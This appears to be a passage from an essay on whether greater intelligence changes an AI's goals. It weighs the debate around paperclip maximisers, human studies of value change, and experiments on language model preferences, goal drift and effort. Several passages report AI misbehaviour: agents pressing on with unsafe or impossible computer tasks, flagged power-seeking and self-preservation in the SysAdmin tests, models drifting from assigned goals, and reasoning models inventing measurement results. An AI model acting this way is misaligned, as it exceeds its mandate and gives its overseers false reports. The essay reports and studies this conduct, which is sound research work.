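This is a persuasive reason to prefer AI systems that follow instructions over systems that maximise something. However, a capable system with an ambitious task also searches for plans. If honesty stands in the way of a plan and schmonesty doesn't, planning will tend to lead the system to the cases in which they differ. The chance of an error is then much higher than one in a thousand, and it rises with the system's ability to find loopholes. Carlsmith himself says that relying on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to turn down power would be extremely dangerous, and that if people ever have to do it, they should move quickly to a safer arrangement.

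Commercial competition differs from lumpenspace's contest between superintelligences because, until AI systems can support themselves, they survive by being useful to the people who pay for them. Carlsmith agrees that customers will want systems that can pursue results over several years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about all future galaxies or pursues long-term results unasked. Companies also lose money when their products disobey. This pressure works against both the paperclip maximiser and Land's self-improving intelligence, but only while people can withdraw disobedient systems and can tell which ones they are, since a system that merely appeared obedient would sell just as well.

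### Minds that people raise

Goertzel, whose metagoals would let an AI's goals change in a controlled way, once headed research at the organisation that became MIRI. In October 2025 he replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.) He accepts that a system could combine a very narrow goal with a deep understanding of the universe, but sees no rational reason to think this likely.

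Goertzel complains that people at MIRI have long reasoned about a mind picked at random from all possible minds. Such a mind would probably care nothing for people, he says, but picking one would be bizarre and difficult. He says developers will instead make what he calls "mind children", which start with some version of human values and are meant to serve at least some humans. Their character will depend on their design, their owners, and the work they do while learning. Goertzel expects a system that can repeatedly improve itself to tend towards complexity and adaptability in its relationships, and away from single-minded optimisation. He is also encouraged that training can already influence how language models behave.

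The point about random minds is a good objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it doesn't answer the argument in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares are also talking about minds that developers train to be helpful, and they claim that the training won't produce the motives the developers intend. Both sides agree that training changes behaviour, but they disagree about what will happen when the system meets situations unlike those in its training. Goertzel says little about this in his essay. Carlsmith replies more directly by discussing how far good behaviour extends to new situations.

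Goertzel and his opponents may also be talking about different kinds of AI. One of his readers pointed out that the book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI, and his own team is building a system called Hyperon on different principles, partly because he thinks it will be better at self-understanding and moral reflection. If he is right that design matters this much, someone could share his optimism about Hyperon and still be quite pessimistic about the systems most large companies are developing.

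He puts much of his hope in decentralisation. He argues that AI is far less likely to have a narrow and destructive goal if thousands or millions of people with different interests help to create and govern it than if a single organisation controls it. Decentralisation would reduce the danger that one developer's mistake harms everyone, and would make an early winner less likely. But it would also create the long contest among many systems that lumpenspace describes. The AIs that spread furthest might be those best at acquiring computers and customers, whatever values their makers had tried to teach them. To prevent this, the participants would have to agree on limits to the competition and enforce them against anyone who gained by breaking them.

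## What human beings show about intelligence and goals

Goertzel's "mind children" would start with some of our values, so it matters whether minds like ours keep or change the values they start with. Human beings are the only general intelligence anyone has observed over whole lifetimes, and both sides use them as evidence.

### Changing a goal or discovering it

Critics such as Müller and Cannon point out that people question their aims, revise them and act on the new ones. A banker may ask at 40 why she wants more money, decide that she has enough, and retrain as a nurse. If human intelligence allows this, they see no reason why a greater intelligence would not.

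Häggström suspects that such flexibility comes from confusion. He takes our obsession with the meaning of life as a sign that we lack clear insight into our own final goals, if we have any. People therefore try one goal after another until something suits them, and others can easily influence them in the meantime. On this account, the banker may always have wanted to be useful but took 20 years to realise it. A paperclip maximiser that knew exactly what it wanted would not have this reason to change goals.

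His example of a human with something like the machine's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother of her welfare money to buy the next shot. The addict can plan and presumably knows what the theft will do to her, so neither ability guarantees that he will stop. But he is a poor model of a mind that is clear about its goal, because many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and some go to great lengths to give it up. Addiction also tends to ruin the patient, long-term planning that would make a paperclip maximiser dangerous.

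The banker's story fits both accounts, since her behaviour before the change would have been the same either way.

### What evolution selected for

Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. Their descendants use contraception and study mathematics, including branches of it with no known use. Some critics infer that intelligence broadens a creature's goals beyond those it started with. People who fear superintelligence infer that a capable mind need not keep the goal that its training was meant to give it. The same facts fit both readings:

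| | Intelligence broadens goals | A mind departs from what shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception | People examined the urge to have children and decided to limit it | People wanted sex and companionship, and found a way to have them without births |
| Mathematics | People came to value for its own sake a skill that was once only useful | Curiosity once led mainly to useful knowledge, and now also leads to things with no use |

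In the right-hand column, people's final goals have not changed. Evolution gave people desires that used to result in children, and they kept those desires when technology broke the connection. A couple using contraception can be pursuing the same final goals as their ancestors by better means. In the left-hand column, reflection has changed what people want. Both have probably happened, and we can't tell from the fall in birth rates how much each contributed.

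Neither reading predicts that an AI will keep the exact goal its designers had in mind, but they differ on what its goals will become. If reflection drives the change, the new goals might be wiser than the old ones. If the AI has merely kept a motive that correlated with good results in training, it could hold on to that motive as firmly as the paperclip maximiser holds on to paperclips. People have sometimes become kinder on reflection, but kindness was not evolution's "goal", so our departure from that goal is no evidence that such departures generally lead to kindness.

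### Many values instead of one

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), by Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, rejects the separation of intelligence from values on evolutionary grounds. An animal would die if it had to wait for natural selection to correct its mistakes, so it needs internal stand-ins, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls "vicarious selectors". A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution added many more selectors, from pain to social norms, but never combined them into a single utility function. They often conflict, so a dieter who remembers the diet when slightly hungry eats without restraint when very hungry. Heylighen regards this conflict as an advantage because each value keeps the others from going to extremes.

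He argues that every intelligence needs such values, because the number of possible plans is too large to search. A chess player with about 30 moves to choose from at each of 60 turns faces 30<sup>60</sup> sequences, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, and real life has no fixed list of moves. A mind has to ignore almost everything, and it uses its values to decide what deserves attention. In Heylighen's view, an agent that judged every step only by its effect on paperclips would never become a threat to us, because it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and every other possible obstacle, and every way of removing each one.

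An agent does need a filter, but the filter can serve a single goal. Chess programs learn which positions deserve attention instead of examining every sequence of moves, and they learn this only in order to win. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work only in a narrow field. But human conquerors gained enormous power in a messy world without listing every obstacle, let alone removing them all. They had many values besides conquest, but much of what helped them, such as knowing which rivals to watch, would have been just as useful to someone with a different purpose.

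Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem as we do, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He argues that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would look for plausible next steps, and that there is zero probability it would suggest human flesh as a raw material. His argument supports the critics on the default claim, as long as a system keeps choosing steps that resemble what people would write. But a system could also use human values to decide what is relevant while pursuing its own aims, as a swindler uses his victims' values. Heylighen warns that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage it to look for loopholes. He also makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves, which might evolve their own values and compete with people for electricity.

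### People who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines human beings whose purpose is to do what ants want, and writes seven short "memoirs" for them. The ants stand for us and the humans for a superintelligence.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and take deep satisfaction in spearing anteaters. When disease kills many of the ants, the humans aren't especially troubled, because their purpose has never led them to study disease. In the second, more inventive humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. Sometimes an anteater eats a significant number of ants before the humans kill it. By the sixth memoir, humans are filling the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants on Earth that have no concept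 of a planet.

The last memoir is by a lowly engineer of ant spaceships. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago, and its members disagree about how to interpret the ants.

Most readers will find these lives absurd and expect the humans to rebel, perhaps because they imagine themselves in the humans' place, with their own love of freedom and indifference to ants. The humans in the stories have neither trait. Conitzer stipulates their values and says he won't try to explain how they could have arisen, since he wants to know whether any such arrangement would be desirable. The stories are therefore no evidence that intelligent beings would keep serving ants. They do show how much sophisticated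 thought could go into serving a purpose that looks trivial from outside, including a lot of thought about what the purpose means.

The Council also faces a human version of an ontology shift, because it has to extend the ants' wishes to subjects they could never understand, such as relativity. Conitzer remarks that if the Council chose to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying more on its own opinion of what is good for ants than on what the ants want. Someone who pursues a goal on another's behalf can bring in their own values wherever the original instructions don't cover a case.

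### How much do adults' values change?

Psychologists have measured how much people's values change, usually by asking them to rate the importance of things such as helpfulness, success or respect for tradition, and then asking again years later.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, studied two groups of Germans. The first was 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, who were 28 on average when researchers began studying their values in 1999 and were followed until 2017. The second was 19,566 people representing the general population, whose values were measured between 1990 and 2016. In these groups, all the values studied kept changing up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth, whereas scholars had broadly assumed that values settle by early adulthood. People came to care more about others' welfare and about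 order and tradition, and less about status and success.

Over shorter periods, people's values can shift considerably relative to one another's. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite an Australian study that measured adults' values twice, two years apart. If everyone had kept exactly the same relative position, the correlation between the two scores would have been 1. It was 0.58 for self-direction, the most stable value, and 0.26 for power, the least stable. Squaring these correlations shows that the earlier scores account for about 34% and 7% of the later differences between people. Some of the apparent change must be noise, since people don't answer a short questionnaire exactly the same way twice.

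These findings count against the view that human beings have one precisely fixed utility function, but they provide much less evidence about goal reflection. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a Dutch study covering 12 years, lists three possible sources of change in adults that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz had proposed: upheavals in society such as war, physical decline, and events such as marriage or retirement. The list doesn't include examining one's values and finding them mistaken. A new parent may start to care more about safety after thinking hard about it, or simply as a result of having a baby.

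People may protect their values to some extent. Researchers who measured English police trainees before training and nine months after it found signs that trainees who already held certain values strongly were more likely to develop them further. This is a little like goal preservation, though it can happen without anyone planning it.

The questionnaires also measure changes of emphasis among many values. Someone whose rating for success falls from 6 to 5 out of 7 still wants to succeed. A paperclip maximiser would have to acquire a concern it had never had, and no one in the German panels was in that position.

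### Do more intelligent people have better values?

If intelligence itself improved people's goals, one would expect more intelligent people to have noticeably better ones. The evidence is mixed.

*Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024), the largest study, tested 15,552 Australian adults. Those with higher general intelligence tended to put more weight on benevolence and universalism (concern for people beyond one's own group), and less on security, tradition and conformity. With so many participants, however, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that someone of above-average intelligence had only about a 53% chance of being above average in benevolence. The participants were also applying for jobs, which gave them a reason to appear benevolent, and more intelligent applicants may have been better at doing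 so.

Zakharin and Bates (2025) report contrary evidence in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, from two studies with 1,320 people in total. According to GOOD magazine's article on the research, *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less*, people with higher cognitive scores gave weaker support to all six moral values tested, including care and equality as well as loyalty, authority and purity.

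The two results may be compatible, because Anglim and Marty used Schwartz's theory, which is mainly about how people rank their values against each other. Suppose one person rates care at 5 and loyalty at 3, while another rates them at 4 and 1. The second person gives both a lower score but puts care further ahead of loyalty. Similarly, more intelligent people could tend to have weaker moral feelings in general but a stronger preference for some moral concerns over others.

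Studies of moral reasoning and prejudice offer the critics little support. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reported three studies of dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several, and found that intelligence was unrelated to whether people judged the sacrifice by its consequences. *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans and found that cognitive ability was a better predictor of which groups people disliked than of a general absence of dislike. People with higher cognitive ability were less prejudiced against groups seen as liberal or unconventional, but more prejudiced against groups seen as conservative or conventional.

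The evidence on conduct is more encouraging. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* summarises earlier research in which people with greater verbal ability were more likely to give to charity, and gave more, even after researchers allowed for income, wealth and education. It also reports an analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by cheating in any one round. Students co-operated 5–8% more for every 100-point increase in their college's average score on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

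But co-operation in a repeated game can be purely selfish. Suppose two players get 3 points each in a round if both co-operate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim nothing. You play ten rounds against somebody who co-operates until you cheat and never again afterwards. If you always co-operate, you get 30 points. If you always cheat, you get 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. A clever egoist will therefore co-operate for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth, for a total of 32. The students' results could reflect better values or a better understanding of the game. Donations to charity are harder to explain as strategy, although a reputation for generosity can be useful too.

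Upbringing also affects how intelligence relates to social attitudes. More intelligent people tend to trust others more, but PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that this link was only about half as strong among people with disadvantaged childhoods. University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* adds that the link was substantially weaker in poorer countries, and suggests that people in harsh surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trusting others benefits them. If so, intelligence helps people learn what their circumstances reward, whether or not that is kindness.

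### One species with shared drives

Everyone in these studies belongs to one species. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values combine drives we share with other mammals, human thinking, and several thousand years of culture. Clever and less clever people alike feel attachment, playfulness, anger and the pain of loss. When the banker reconsiders her career, she can draw on some concern for others that she already has.

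Comparing people with each other therefore can't show what intelligence would do without those drives. The range of human intelligence is also small compared with the gap between us and a superintelligence, so even a strong trend among people might not continue. And every human being depends on others. Even the most powerful dictator needs guards who will obey him and doctors who won't poison him, and he usually depended on adults as a child. An AI without serious rivals might have none of these reasons to care what others think.

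Human examples are much better for refuting sweeping claims about intelligence and goals than for supporting them. Humans revise their aims, so high intelligence doesn't require a fixed goal. Human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee good values either, since some brilliant people are cruel. But we can't infer from these examples how often an artificial mind would revise a trivial goal, or what it would choose instead.

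People nevertheless seem to carry their expectations over to machines. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of them, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased its intelligence and rated it again. The second time, they rated it as more moral but also more dangerous. Myers and Everett accept that evolution may have produced some real connection between intelligence and morality in human beings. They also accept that more capable AI models currently tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to developers' safety training. To find out what intelligence contributes by itself, researchers would need to vary a mind's abilities and training separately, which they can't do with people.

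## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can vary the abilities and training of language models separately, at least to a degree. They can give the same test to models of several sizes, ask one model the same question a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers, and change its goal by editing a sentence. Since 2025, several teams have used these methods to test how closely language models resemble fixed-goal optimisers. In these experiments, a "preference" is only a pattern in what a model chooses, whether or not the model has feelings.

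### Do models rank outcomes consistently?

An optimiser with one utility function would never have circular preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do, using 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and looked for the utility function that best reproduced the answers.

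A model may answer differently each time, so the method gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where *Φ* turns the fraction into a probability using the standard bell curve. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

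Utility functions of this kind fitted the larger models better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves. For instance, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average for the individual candidates. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

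The coherence argument predicts this trend for more capable systems, but nobody was pumping money out of these models, so their consistency must have some other source. Unlike a paperclip maximiser's, their utility functions covered hundreds of matters, and they included some rankings that no developer is likely to have intended. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. Larger models' utility functions also resembled one another more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because large models learn from much the same text. If so, the resemblance need not mean that intelligence draws minds towards the same goals.

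One of their results fits the fixed-goal model badly. They offered models $1,000 immediately or some other sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. On one such curve, money that is *n* months away is worth its face value divided by 1 + 0.1*n*. A payment of $1,500 in a year is then worth about $680, so the model takes the $1,000 now. If both payments are five years further off, the $1,500 is worth about $183 and the $1,000 about $143, so the model prefers to wait for the $1,500. A model that applied the same curve whenever somebody asked would plan to wait and then switch to the $1,000 as the date approached, which an optimiser with one unchanging goal wouldn't do.

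Because the models have to choose, researchers also can't tell indifference from a preferential gap, and Thornley's argument depends on that distinction. Somebody with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album still has to answer "A" or "B". Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not hold up when they let a model say it was indifferent.

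In one study, researchers asked five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They asked each question in several formats, reversing the order of the answer scale or changing whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. Neither change affects the meaning of the question, yet changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

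Other studies also found that the order of the options matters, but their results on wording differ. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), all six models chose quite differently when the researchers reordered the options, but paraphrasing the question mostly made no difference. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that phrasing did matter. Models seemed more likely to choose the first option when a question was worded as a command, and a phrasing that had this effect for names was likely to have it for cities too. Answers can also vary when the question is identical. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put each question to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times and found inconsistent answers to more than half of the emoji-prediction questions, though both models were highly consistent in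 mathematics.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders of the options to remove the effect of order. After averaging, a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent between the two. The average may describe thousands of conversations well but poorly predict what the model will do in any one of them.

Random variation around a single ranking doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare every pair among 50 items in tasks such as choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, or the person a runaway car should hit. If one ranking plus random noise produced the answers, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule by more than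 noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

This is compatible with the figure of under 1% in *Utility Engineering*, because a model can break the rule without having circular preferences. If it picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, it breaks the rule but still ranks A above B and B above C. Chawla and colleagues also used fairly small models, none with more than about 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

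They propose that each model mixes several internally consistent rankings, much as the company board in Bales's example mixes the views of its directors. On the runaway-car dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of 2.6 rankings in human answers and 4.9 in those of DeepSeek-R1 14B, although it was less reliable above four. It found only one in Gemma 4 31B. The proposal can't fully explain the results, because in several cases the method found a single ranking for a model whose answers had failed the test for one. Some models also appeared to mix several rankings of cities by population, where only one ranking is correct, so a mixture doesn't prove that a model has competing values.

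Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what someone else would want, a task people increasingly give them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the figures. The study tested the models' estimates of a customer's preferences, not the models' own, but an assistant that serves a customer's goal can only be as consistent as its understanding of that goal.

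The trend in *Utility Engineering* may well continue in more capable systems, but the 23 models differed in their training as well as their size, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. It also measured answers to hypothetical questions, whereas the danger from a superintelligence would come from its actions.

### Do preferences motivate anything?

A paperclip maximiser would work harder on an essay if a better essay earned it more paperclips. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven recent models are motivated in this way. They first measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities, and found them very consistent. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking.

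They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's work won. One version of each prompt offered an outcome near the top of that model's ranking, and another offered one near the bottom. Three other models judged the results without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered.

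| What the prompt changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a real effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The figure for preferred outcomes is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, the result expected if the change made no difference. The effort result shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell. So the models had stable rankings of outcomes, but these did not visibly lead them to try harder.

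The models did no better with a preferred outcome than with no prize, and the appeal for effort shows that they were not already doing their best. The result therefore can't be explained by saying that they made a full effort to save lives of any nationality. A more serious doubt is whether a model treats an imaginary sponsor's promise as a real consequence. The models did not simply ignore the prize, since harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work. But that response may have come directly from training to avoid harm.

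Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is evidence against treating a utility function inferred from a questionnaire as the goal a model will pursue. It can't show that later systems will have the same gap between preference and effort. Training that rewards results on long tasks could close the gap, and the study did not include the most capable models of its time.

### Are the mistakes consistent?

If a capable system pursues the wrong goal, its failures should all lean the same way. If it has no stable goal, they should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's errors into bias, the part that repeats each time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

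$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

Suppose we tell three machines to make exactly 100 paperclips, and each tries twice. A machine's bias is the distance between its average and 100, and its variance is the average squared distance of its attempts from that average.

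| Machine | Attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 and 112 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| B | 96 and 112 | 16 | 64 | 80 | 80% |
| C | 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Machine A behaves as if its target were 110. Machine B makes smaller errors overall, but most of its error is scatter. A system can therefore become both more accurate and more incoherent.

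Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of quantities.

The clearest finding is that more of the models' error came from variance when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Long reasoning usually goes with hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

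Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. The errors they still made were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more inconsistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In another experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. This is close to building an optimiser on purpose, since the models had a single clear objective. As the models grew, bias shrank faster than variance, which means the models learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

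Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to a quarter, so machine B's would fall from 64 to 16. Its bias would stay the same, and its error-incoherence would drop from 80% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they combined answers from o4-mini. They point out that a system acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again. But a capable system could compare several plans before it acts, which would remove some of the variance.

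They conclude that failures of advanced AI will tend to resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. The results are good evidence against assuming that greater ability automatically produces a coherent optimiser, as Soares expects it eventually will. They are weaker evidence about danger, because error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. If a larger model cut machine B's total error from 80 to 20, and variance accounted for 18 of the remaining 20, its incoherence would rise to 90% even though both kinds of error fell.

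The tasks also had right answers that developers were trying to teach. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the training target is mistaken, greater ability would reduce other errors but not that one, leaving a system that reliably does the wrong thing. Varied behaviour can still serve a fixed goal. A footballer who always shoots penalties to the left is easy to stop, so game theorists recommend mixing left and right unpredictably. A superintelligence with opponents might do the same, and a test that treated the variation as inconsistency would miss the goal behind it.

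### Do models stick to the goal they are given?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well four models kept to a goal by making them portfolio managers at an imaginary firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives first, gave them the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. In each simulation, they had to choose between the two goals. They then received news stories and emails from unhappy colleagues that put pressure on them to pursue the other goal, but no orders to change.

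The goal-drift score compares this with a run without pressure. If a model puts 80% of its available money into the right shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the instructions stated the goal briefly, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions added that this was the model's "one and only goal".

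In a harder version, the models were told to pursue profit for a while, as a means to cutting emissions later, and then to switch back. This tested on a small scale whether a means can become an end, as lumpenspace expects to happen in the most successful systems. All the models drifted more when they had pursued profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its original goal after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Models were worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

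Arike and colleagues think the models drifted mainly because they imitated the earlier text. When the researchers replaced a model's past replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such examples, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. A single long but meaningless message had much less effect. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, the models kept doing what the earlier text showed them doing and had not come to value profit.

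Newer models keep to their goals better, but not in every test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all the new models kept to their goal for 30 rounds with only minor fluctuations. The team then had them take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini and showed them the record of its drift. Several continued the drift, while others stated the correct goal but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the stock-trading tests.

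In a further test, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds and then received a system prompt instruction to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit, but this may be because they didn't register the new instruction, rather than because they were preserving their goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched, so reasoning made it more likely to replace its goal.

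The values a model learns in training also affect which goals last. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave programming agents rules for a series of tasks. The agents were much more likely to break a rule that conflicted with a value such as security or privacy than one that supported it. This gives critics some support, because it suggests that a system with several commitments can resist an assigned goal that conflicts with some of them. The same tendency would be a problem if the trained values, rather than the assigned goal, were mistaken.

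None of these experiments tested the kind of goal that worries people most. The models received their goals as text in a prompt, which other text can outweigh, whereas a superintelligence's final goal would presumably come from training. Arike and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that their simulation was already too simple to measure drift reliably in the best models of early 2025. The improvement since then does suggest that models' inability to stay on task is a temporary obstacle to long plans.

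### How much effort do they put into it?

An agent can remember its goal and still pursue it half-heartedly. Ordinary test scores don't reveal this, because a poor result may come from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

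$$GD = \frac{R_{actual} - R_{random}}{R_{full} - R_{random}}$$

Here *R* is the average result. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than choosing at random.

In one task, eight models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were inaccurate. The researchers first tested how well each model could estimate a single block's height when that was its only task, and used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. The score is the model's actual gain over the average random tower, divided by the gain it should be able to make. If random towers average 15 cm, a model that should be able to reach 17.5 cm but builds a 17 cm tower scores (17 − 15) ÷ (17.5 − 15) = 0.8.

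Most models did not fully use their abilities, though the tasks involved at most five blocks. They took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but models still did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. The models ranked in much the same order on different tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly stable trait.

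This resembles Grace's pseudo-agents more than Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. But developers may have trained the models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be serving another aim. Everitt and colleagues recognise this and measure only effort towards the goal in the prompt. They ran their tests in the spring of 2025 and left out models that reason at length, which often invented measurement results.

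In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B navigated a simple grid in a generally purposeful way, but was distracted by objects that looked like goals and were irrelevant to its task.

Other agents pursue a goal too eagerly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer as a person would, giving them tasks that were unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the agents showed an intention to press on in 80.8% of cases. One agent, Computer-Use-Preview, showed the intention in 73.3% of cases and completed the undesirable action in 43.3%. These results are limited evidence for the single-mindedness of the paperclip maximiser. The runs had at most 15 steps, and an agent may press on because it never considers whether a task makes sense, rather than because it is protecting a goal against objections.

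An optimiser should also seek power when that helps it reach its goal. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave seven frontier models tasks designed to reveal behaviour such as self-preservation, acquiring resources or concealing their actions. Another model, acting as judge, flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks, but human checkers rejected 11 of the flagged cases, so the true rate may be lower. A rate this low is reassuring about the models tested in those conditions, though it would still mean about 18 cases per thousand tasks. It is weaker evidence about stronger systems, because the fixed-goal model predicts that an agent, like the one in the steel example, will seek power only when it expects the attempt to further its goal.

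### What happens when models examine their own values?

Experiments on goal reflection are the most relevant to the main dispute. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, so each version helped write the instructions for the next. The paper compared the values in the first and last prompts of 54 runs, using a language model to name and sort the themes. Some values remained very stable, although the runs varied widely in length.

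Acknowledging uncertainty appeared in six to nine runs of each Claude model and of GPT-5.1, but in only one run each of GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini. Gemini kept changing the character it described for itself and showed no settled values of its own.

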